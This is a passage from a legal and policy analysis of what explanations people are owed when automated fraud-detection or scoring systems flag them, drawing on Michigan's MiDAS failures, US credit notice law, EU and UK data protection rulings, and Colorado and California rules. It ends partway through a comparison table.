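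The agency's director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month the US Department of Labor told her that every fraud finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make the finding. She replied that her staff had found no such restriction in the rules.

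An initial review of 22,427 cases overturned 93% of the fraud findings. The final review, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes, covered 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
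| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is roughly 44,000 wrong accusations, or 70% of the total. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% figure therefore understates how well MiDAS found overpayments, but the system labeled mistakes as fraud. The error rate was lower in cases with an investigator, though still more than two in five. That drop is encouraging, but the agency may have referred the stronger cases to investigators.

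Claimants had resolved only another 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the combined total. This supports Kaminski and Urban's view that individual rights and system-wide checks are each inadequate without the other. Appeals alone would have left most of the errors uncorrected, but without a right to respond, people like Bauserman would have had to wait for a review that began years later.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, but refunds don't reflect all of the harm. According to its earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), refunds were due in only 13% of the reversed cases, though the other claimants had also been accused of fraud. One woman, whose story appeared in the local newspaper Northern Express, spent a year and a half clearing her name and learned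 the details of the claim against her only at the end.

These claimants had mixed results in court. In 2019 the federal appeals court allowed a due process claim to continue because the plaintiffs alleged that they had lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. Lawson later rejected two contractors' argument that, as private companies, they could not be sued for violating constitutional rights. So a company that helps run a government system may share the government's duties.

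The trial court then refused to let the federal case proceed as a class action. The four remaining plaintiffs had been targeted by MiDAS but had not immediately lost any benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. That requirement protects officials from personal liability, and a ruling based on it does not mean that the procedures were lawful.

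Bauserman's case, in the state courts, went further. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless another adequate remedy existed. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weighed several factors before allowing damages, and would have refused them here. The state agreed later that year to settle the case for $20 million, so it never went to trial.

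### Matching the duty to the consequence

*Mathews* is a flexible standard for judges, but a caseworker with hundreds of flags needs something simpler. The scale below sets a minimum for each kind of consequence, and each row adds to the duties above it. The scale does not cover cases in which a deployer may keep something secret.

| What happens to the person | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|
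| Staff check existing records and close the flag, and the person feels nothing | A public description of the system and its error rates, and a rule that closed flags do not count against anyone later |
| The flag causes a delay or a request for information | A prompt message saying that a check is under way, what would settle it, how long it should take and whom to contact |
| The deployer refuses, suspends or closes something | The reasons and evidence, a real chance to answer, human review, and interim protection where the person depends on the payment or service |
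| The deployer accuses the person to a third party | A finding by a human on stronger evidence, notice of who received the accusation, and a correction to every recipient if it proves wrong |

Staff should classify a case by its effect on the person, whatever the organisation calls it. A two-day delay to a tax refund is usually an inconvenience, but a two-month delay may be no different from a refusal. For someone with no savings, even a week's delay may be. The person's importance to the organisation should make no difference. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the advantage elites have in getting human attention while automated systems handle everyone else.

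A duty to notify everyone a system flags would be expensive and sometimes cruel. To reach the senders of 950 harmful messages, the message company in the earlier example would also have to tell the senders of 99,999 harmless ones that its software had suspected them. Many would be frightened, and some would stop using the service or write less freely. A benefits agency that sent a letter about every closed flag would have to pay for the postage and for answering calls about the letters. People would also learn to ignore its letters, which is dangerous if the agency later treats silence as evidence of fraud.

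These objections are strong enough to rule out individual notices for flags that have no effect on the person. They do not apply when a flag causes a delay or refusal, because the person will notice that anyway, and an unexplained missing payment is likely to frighten her more than a clear letter. The greater risk is that deployers will call too many flags trivial. An organisation that relies on this exception should regularly check a random sample of closed flags to see whether any delayed a payment, changed a later score or reached another organisation, and should tell the person affected if one did.

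## What American credit law requires a notice to say

Two federal statutes, but not the US Constitution, give people a right to an explanation from a private lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a creditor to give its reasons for refusing credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires an organisation that acts against someone because of a consumer report to name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to dispute errors in it. Both statutes date from the 1970s. They help an applicant with an unpaid debt on file much more than one whom a lender suspects of fraud.

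### When a creditor must explain itself

Congress passed the ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later added the duty to give reasons. A Senate committee expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions, according to a passage from its report that Law.co reproduces. The committee also wanted applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

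The duty applies when a creditor takes "adverse action". The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* defines this as denying or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing credit arrangement, or refusing to lend substantially the amount or on the terms requested. Regulation B, the detailed rules maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), divides adverse action into three kinds, which America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action* quotes in full. The first is refusing an application without making a counteroffer that the applicant accepts. The second is refusing a request for a higher limit. The third is closing an account or worsening its terms, such as by halving one customer's credit limit, without doing the same to nearly all accounts of that class. A bank that halves every customer's limit therefore doesn't owe them a notice.

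Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. When it acts on an existing account, it has 30 days afterwards to notify the customer and must explain its action, but it doesn't have to give any warning. A bank can therefore close a customer's credit card on 1 March and write to her on 31 March.

The notice must normally be in writing. It must state what the creditor has done, give the creditor's name and address, summarise the ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that enforces it. The creditor can then either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the creditor has 30 days to answer. Even if she asks on the day the notice arrives, she could wait two months from her application to learn why the creditor refused her. Businesses with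 revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them.

### Specific and principal reasons

The notice must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rejects two common explanations, that the applicant did not meet the creditor's internal standards and that she did not reach a qualifying score. Both would be true of almost any refusal, so they give her no information beyond the refusal and nothing to check. If the notice instead lists "delinquent credit obligations", she can look for the debt and may find that it belongs to someone else with the same name. Vague explanations would also defeat Congress's first purpose, since a lender that discriminates could use them as easily as an honest one.

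The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. A lender must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If an applicant passes a computer's scoring but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders also have some choice in how they calculate which factors mattered most.

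Many lenders start from the sample forms in the regulation's appendix, which list reasons to tick. A lender is not allowed to simply tick the closest one. The appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that accepts references only from banks. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", because an applicant told she has "insufficient credit references" might waste time collecting them from finance companies.

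Under the commentary, a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess what that means, but "number of accounts" might mean too many or too few. More seriously, the creditor does not have to state the value it recorded. An applicant who has lived in her house for six years could read "length of residence" without discovering that the creditor had recorded six months.

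This limit is partly reasonable, because lenders often know that a factor predicts missed payments without knowing why, and a short list is easier to read than a statistical explanation. But neither reason justifies withholding the recorded value. "Length of residence: 6 months" is hardly longer than "Length of residence", and it would let the applicant spot the mistake at once.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

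The FCRA gives people a way to see the records behind a decision. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report must tell the person and provide:

- the name, address and telephone number of the reporting agency
- a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it
- notice of her right to a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days
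- notice of her right to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete with the agency
- any credit score used in the decision, with information about it

According to a Federal Reserve rule reproduced by Severson & Werson (2011), the information about the score includes the range of possible scores, the score's date and source, and up to four key factors that lowered it. It can include a fifth if one of the key factors is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit.

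These key factors, which explain the applicant's credit score, are easy to confuse with the principal reasons that the ECOA requires, which explain the lender's decision. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's score to 680, which was still high enough for the lender, but it refused her because her income was too low. Her notice would list the card balances as a key factor and her income as the principal reason. If it listed only the balances, she might spend months paying them down and then be refused again for the same reason. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender therefore cannot use one list in place of the other. A lender also cannot satisfy the ECOA by disclosing only that it consulted a credit report.

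For someone with a false record, the free report is probably the most useful part of either statute, because she can read the data herself. But her dispute goes to the reporting agency, not the lender that refused her. Neither section 1681m nor the notice rules in Regulation B require the lender to reconsider once the agency has corrected its file. She may have to apply again, and if she was trying to buy a house, someone else may have bought it by then.

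The Senate committee predicted that giving reasons would have a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". It made this prediction before the law required such notices, so it isn't evidence that recipients read them, understand them or do anything differently. Few taxpayers responded in the experiment with letters to people who had not completed the IRS's identity check, which is a reason for caution. But the letters did raise the response rate, so a notice can be worth sending even if most people don't act on it.

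A lender could test its notices fairly cheaply. It could ask a sample of recipients why they think it refused them, and compare their answers with the reasons on file. It could also count how many dispute a record, how many succeed, and how many of those then get credit. The last figure matters most to the applicant, because a corrected report is of little use to her if the lender still refuses her credit.

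### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 amendments

The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that the CFPB, in Circular 2022-03, told creditors not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough.

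Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, argued that the CFPB's second circular contradicted the law and created uncertainty. The law firm Skadden (2024) found that the circular's treatment of the sample forms followed Regulation B closely, but that other passages required more specificity from lenders using AI. One of these passages concerned an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of her profession. The older commentary already requires the lender to disclose her profession if that was a principal reason, so only the amount of further detail was open to dispute.

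The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, and the withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, points out that the CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general and did not criticise the reasoning of any particular document. It also notes that the statutes, regulations and official commentary did not change.

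The withdrawal didn't change lenders' legal duties, because circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements, as the CFPB explains in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The ECOA still entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, with no exception for lenders that can't understand their own models. But lenders now have less reason to expect the CFPB to investigate, because the agency announced at the same time that it was reducing its enforcement work. State attorneys general and other regulators can still enforce federal consumer finance law.

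In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B itself. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), its final rule, made three main changes:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it fell disproportionately on a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.
- It restricted special credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups.

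The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It did not change the notice requirements or the definition of adverse action. A lender that rejects someone as ineligible for one of the special programmes must still notify them. The limit on explaining "how or why" also remains in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*.

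The amendments may nevertheless make a notice less useful to some recipients. Suppose an applicant learns that a lender refused her because of her length of residence, and that this factor mostly excludes people born abroad. Under the old regulation, she could have argued that the practice was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way. Under the new one, she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. NCLC notes that a court could reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, and that other laws may still help her, including the Fair Housing Act if she wanted a mortgage. A lawsuit that began with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is also under way.

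### How far the rules cover suspicion of fraud

Neither statute imposes a general duty to tell someone that a system has flagged her for fraud. What she learns depends on what the company did next and whose information it used.

| What happened | Notice under the ECOA? | Notice under the FCRA? |
|---|---|---|
| An issuer declined a credit card payment on suspicion of fraud | No | Not if the issuer used only its own records |
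| A bank froze a deposit account | No | Not if the bank used only its own records |
| A lender could not confirm an applicant's identity | Yes, but it may be only a request for information | Yes, if the lender refused credit because of a consumer report |
| A lender refused credit because of a fraud score | Yes | Depends on who supplied the score |

The clearest gap in the notice requirement is for declined card payments. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a creditor that refuses a payment at the point of sale does not take adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, such as heavy use of the card in a short time. If a traveller buys six things in an afternoon and her card is then declined at her hotel, the ECOA gives her no right to a notice.

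This exclusion is partly reasonable, because a letter 30 days later would be useless to someone standing at a hotel desk. She needs a text message asking whether the payment is hers, but the ECOA doesn't require that either. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that a refusal still counts as adverse action if it amounts to closing her account or worsening its terms, and the bank is not doing the same to nearly all similar accounts. A customer whose card has failed for weeks might therefore have a claim to an explanation.

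The ECOA usually doesn't cover a frozen deposit account. Regulation B defines credit as a right to defer payment of a debt, and a customer trying to withdraw her wages or make an ordinary debit card payment is using her own money. So someone who can't pay her rent because of a freeze may have less right to an explanation than someone refused a store card.

The FCRA could help some of these customers because its definition of adverse action is broader, as Consumer Compliance Outlook notes. A bank that turns away a new depositor because of a consumer report probably has to send her a notice, even though she did not ask for credit. But many freezes start with a bank's own monitoring of payments. If the bank consulted no outside source, the FCRA does not require it to explain the freeze. If it has reported its suspicion to the authorities, it must keep that report confidential.

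When an identity check fails during a credit application, the lender can send one of two letters. If it refuses the application, it must give specific reasons. If it needs more from the applicant, it can instead send a notice of incompleteness, which lists the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that the lender will not consider the application further without a reply. The notice may be better for an honest applicant, because "Please send a copy of your driving licence by 14 May" tells her exactly what to do, whereas a list of reasons may not.

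If she replies on time, the lender must reconsider and, if it still refuses, send an adverse action notice within 30 days, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. If she misses the deadline, the lender has no further obligation to her. This is harsh on someone who never received the letter, but milder than the IRS's practice, because the lender closes the file without presuming that she is a thief. A lender that already had enough information to decide can't disguise a refusal as an "incomplete application" and must give its real reasons.

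Lenders might try to rely on another exclusion, for credit that the law prohibits them from extending. A bank could argue that the law bars it from lending to someone whose identity it could not verify. The argument would depend on what the law required, and it should fail if the applicant had met the legal standard but not a stricter one the bank set itself.

When a lender refuses an application because of a fraud score, the ECOA applies in full. The commentary mentions suspected fraud only as a reason for declining payments at the point of sale, and refusing a loan application is adverse action whatever the lender's reason. A notice that said only "you did not pass our fraud checks" would very likely be inadequate, because it refers to an internal standard and gives none of the factors behind the score.

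A lender can probably comply with the law without mentioning fraud. Suppose Daniel Reyes, an invented applicant, asks for a car loan a month after moving from Ohio to Texas. The lender's software gives his application a high fraud score because he has a new telephone number and a new address. The lender suspects that someone is impersonating him and refuses the loan. The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it could list only "length of residence" and "telephone number".

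Reyes would naturally conclude that he should wait a year and try again. If he knew that the lender doubted his identity, he could settle the matter that afternoon with his lease and driving licence. The notice is written for someone who needs recourse, but Reyes needs a way to contest a mistake. Regulation B allows the lender to add, "We could not confirm that it was you who applied", but does not clearly require it.

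Reyes's rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act depend on where the fraud score came from. If it was part of a consumer report, the lender must name the agency that supplied the report, and Reyes can get a free copy and dispute any errors. Even then he may not learn the score, because the duty to disclose a number covers credit scores, and a fraud score may not count as one.

If the lender calculated the score from the applicant's application and its own files, the FCRA gives him nothing. If the damaging information came from a fraud-detection company that is not a consumer reporting agency, the lender must tell him that he has 60 days to ask about it in writing. If he asks, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information", but section 1681m does not require it to name the company. Nor does that part of the statute give him a copy of the record or a right to dispute it. Two applicants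 with the same false entry could therefore have very different chances of removing it, depending on whether the company that supplied it is legally a consumer reporting agency.

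## What European, British and US state law requires

The US credit statutes seldom cover a suspended benefit or a frozen bank account. European data protection law can cover both, because it applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. The European Union (EU), the UK, Colorado and California have rules for automated decisions in general. A flagged person's rights under these rules often depend on whether a member of staff approved the system's result and whether the system was used to detect fraud.

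### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose of such laws, so a flagged taxpayer's protection may differ between member states.

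Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation must normally answer within a month. When Article 22 covers a decision, the organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Suppose a claimant in Lyon loses a benefit for the same reason as Joan. She can ask for the record of her outbound flight, subject to exceptions that protect investigations, even if a caseworker rather than a computer stopped her payment. But she has a clear right to learn how the system used that record only if no human took a meaningful part in the decision.

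### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries that the applicant said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

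The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If the banks turn away almost everyone with a high score, the company may owe those people an explanation. Daniel Reyes could not expect as much from a similar supplier in the United States. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

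It is less certain how the ruling applies to an agency whose staff act on a score the agency calculates itself. If staff nearly always follow the score, it determines the outcome just as surely as a score from another company would. But the Court was partly concerned that one company would hold the information while another made the decision, which does not happen within a single agency.

### What the explanation must contain

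In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain. Its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

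The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). An algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to her.

For example, the agency could send Joan every weight in its model and the inequality p̂(x̃) > τ, which correctly describes her flag, and she would still not know that the problem was a missing return flight. The agency would come much closer to the Court's standard if it wrote: "We compared your name and date of birth with airline passenger lists. They showed a flight out on 3 March and no flight back, and this raised your score more than anything else. If they had shown a return flight, we would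 not have flagged your claim."

The Dun & Bradstreet case also concerned trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. This means the company can't decide alone what stays secret, but the process is slow, and few people will go to court over a €10 phone contract.

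### Four safeguards in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter restrictions when they use sensitive data such as health records. In exchange, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards. The organisation must:

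- give the person information about the decision
- enable her to make representations about it
- enable her to obtain human intervention
- enable her to contest it

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains what each of the four safeguards involves. The March 2026 text is a draft, so a deployer should look for a final version before relying on its wording. The safeguards themselves are in the statute, so they do not depend on the guidance.

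Information about the decision must concern the actual outcome for this person, so an organisation cannot just repeat the general description of its system from its privacy notice. For a loan, the ICO suggests that someone might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The organisation should also disclose whether data from another body influenced the decision. Joan would then learn that the border ministry had supplied the flight records. When the organisation announces the decision, it should also explain how to challenge it.

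According to the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another part of the draft, this is one of three points at which an organisation must tell people about automated decisions. The other two are when the organisation first collects their data and when they ask to see that data. Like the Court of Justice, the ICO warns against overly technical accounts of algorithms or code.

The right to make representations includes the chance to supply information the organisation missed. Human intervention means a trained person with authority to change the outcome reviews the case. That person should have all the data the system used and must consider any new evidence from the claimant. Random spot checks by managers do not count, because the claimant must be able to start the review herself. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes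 may indicate a fault in the system.

The organisation must act on a challenge without undue delay and within one month. It can take another two months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must tell her about the extension and explain why within the first month. None of the four safeguards requires it to keep paying her in the meantime. Three months without child benefit would cost a family with two children about £584.

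### Content and accounts under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores content for its users) must send a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, stops payments to them, or suspends their account because it considers their content illegal or against its terms. This applies whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect. The service does not have to send one to people whose electronic contact details it lacks or who post deceptive commercial content in bulk.

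Suppose a platform's software mistakes a trader's antique letter openers for prohibited weapons and hides her listings. The platform must tell her what it has restricted, for how long and in which countries, and what facts it relied on. It must cite the law or contract term she supposedly broke and explain why the listings break it. It must also say whether software detected the listings and whether software made the decision to hide them. If an employee clicked "approve", the platform's statement about how the decision was made would change, but it would still have to give her an explanation.

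Online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' content to the public, must also let a user complain free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If she is still dissatisfied, she can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex dispute, and charges her little or nothing. Its decision does not bind the platform, but she can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint and dispute rules, but not from the duty to give reasons.

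The Act therefore gives the trader more protection than the GDPR gives many benefit claimants who have far more to lose. However, this protection starts only when the service restricts something, so the service need not tell a user that software flagged a post if it takes no action on the post.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

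Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The introductory text that Springlex, an online edition of the Act, prints beside the article refers to decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it should be most useful to people whose cases involved enough human work to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

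Whether it helps a flagged person depends mostly on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Joan's agency would probably be covered if it were in the EU and its software met the Act's definition of AI. The list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. A customer could therefore demand an explanation under Article 86 for a loan refused because of an AI credit score, but not for an account frozen because of a fraud score.

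The exception goes further than the need for secrecy justifies. The usual argument for such an exception is that explanations help fraudsters adapt, which is a fair reason to limit what a bank tells its customers. But most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems concern matters such as data quality, testing and human oversight. The exception removes these duties too, although a bank could carry them out without telling a fraudster anything.

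The start date of Article 86 is also unclear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date of 2 August 2026. An amending regulation of July 2026 does not name Article 86 among the provisions it postpones, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the European Union did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, these rules and most duties of deployers now start on 2 December 2027, including the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

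It is doubtful that anyone can demand an explanation of a high-risk system before the rules for identifying such systems apply. The amended Article 111 is a further obstacle because it applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this excludes every system in use today, so a lender that keeps its present credit model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

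### Colorado's law and its exception for fraud

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that enforcement was already suspended because of xAI's suit, which was brought against the earlier law. But Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline on 20 November, so deployers should not count on a delay.

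The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score can meet this test even if a caseworker makes the final decision.

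Colorado requires deployers to give a general notice before using such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal or another adverse outcome, they have 30 days to send the person a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. They must also explain how she can exercise her rights and find out more, including the tool's name and the sources of her data. A lender can do all this in its federal credit notice if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

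The person can ask to correct wrong data, but not to change a score or prediction. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output and has authority to override the decision. These are good standards, but the deployer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company might argue that an hour of staff time is unreasonable for a dispute over $100, even if $100 is a lot of money to the customer.

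Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must normally first give a deployer 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January, but these were still an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to prepare. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. That focus would also do little to help people who never receive a notice because of ordinary carelessness.

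For flagged people, the statute's main weakness is its list of exclusions. The statute excludes content moderation, cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering controls and "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", including identity verification and "monitoring, and reporting controls required under state or federal law". If "required under state or federal law" applies only to the controls at the end of the list, the exclusion covers nearly all fraud detection. If it applies to everything in the list, a lender that voluntarily bought a fraud score would still owe Reyes a notice.

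Another provision allows deployers to withhold anything that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of fraud prevention programmes required by law. This gives some support to the narrower reading, because the provision would be largely unnecessary if the statute did not apply to fraud prevention at all. Still, legislatures often include overlapping protections, and a company that wants to avoid sending notices will prefer the broader reading. An agency that used a system like MiDAS could also argue for the broader reading, although the system's automated findings of fraud also decided who could keep their benefits.

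### California's rules

The rules on automated decisions in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to businesses from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan). They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Before using an automated system, a business must explain how the system works and what rights people have. If someone asks afterwards, the business must tell them why it used the system, how the system processed their data, what output it produced and how that output affected the decision. The business usually has 45 days to answer and can extend this to 90.

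The business must offer people either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human who can overturn it. No business will want suspected fraudsters to opt out of fraud checks, so a flagged customer is likely to get an appeal. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider the information the customer sends in.

Unlike Colorado's law, these rules do not exclude systems that detect fraud. A business may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its defences against fraud or security incidents, but the customer keeps her right to opt out or appeal. If the business refuses part of a request for access, it must normally explain why and disclose the rest. If it has used a system on someone more than four times in a year, it may give only a summary of the outputs and the factors that mattered on average, which would not help much with a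 single mistaken flag.

California's rules do not apply to businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, or to government bodies, so they do not help Californians claiming benefits. The state's privacy statute also exempts information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what banks hold on their customers. Insurers are exempt for the data they use to handle claims.

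### How a brief human step can remove these duties

California's rules apply only when a business makes a decision without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision, such as a score used as a key factor, but the final version left these out. The British safeguards and Article 22 of the GDPR have the same limit. If a member of staff takes a meaningful part in the decision, the person affected has no right under these rules to an explanation or an appeal.

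A reasonable argument for this is that almost every office decision now involves a computer, and a caseworker who weighs the evidence has already provided some of the protection that human intervention is meant to give. But a claimant can't tell whether someone reviewed the case carefully or just clicked to approve the flag, which takes much less time. A clerk who spent one minute approving each of the 28,800 flags in the earlier example would need 480 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work. Spending half an hour on each would take one person about seven years.

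A clerk's one-minute review should not be enough to remove the duties. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the ICO says that the involvement must not be a token gesture. California requires the reviewer to understand the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. HMRC's statement that staff had made its suspensions by hand would not be enough to show that it met any of these tests.

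A flagged person will find it hard to prove that a review was a formality. She needs to know how the organisation made its decision, but it may refuse to tell her on the ground that a human was involved. A regulator can investigate more easily because it can demand records of how long staff spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the system. In Joan's score band, where only 14% of flags are right, competent reviewers should clear most claimants. If they approve 98% of the flags, they are correcting almost none of the system's mistakes. A high approval rate would be less suspicious in a band where 95% of flags are right.

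An explanation is still necessary after a real review, because many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when an investigator had taken part.

Colorado's test avoids this gap because a tool can materially influence a human's decision, but the exclusion for fraud prevention may still leave flagged people with nothing. In California, a business that uses a fraud score has to explain it unless a human reviews the case. A deployer that works in several places could avoid these distinctions by sending the same explanation whether or not staff were involved. It usually has to write to the person anyway, and Joan needs to know about the missing return flight whether staff or an automated system stopped her payment.

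### The duties compared

| Law | Who must be told, and what | When | Appeal | Main gap for flagged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
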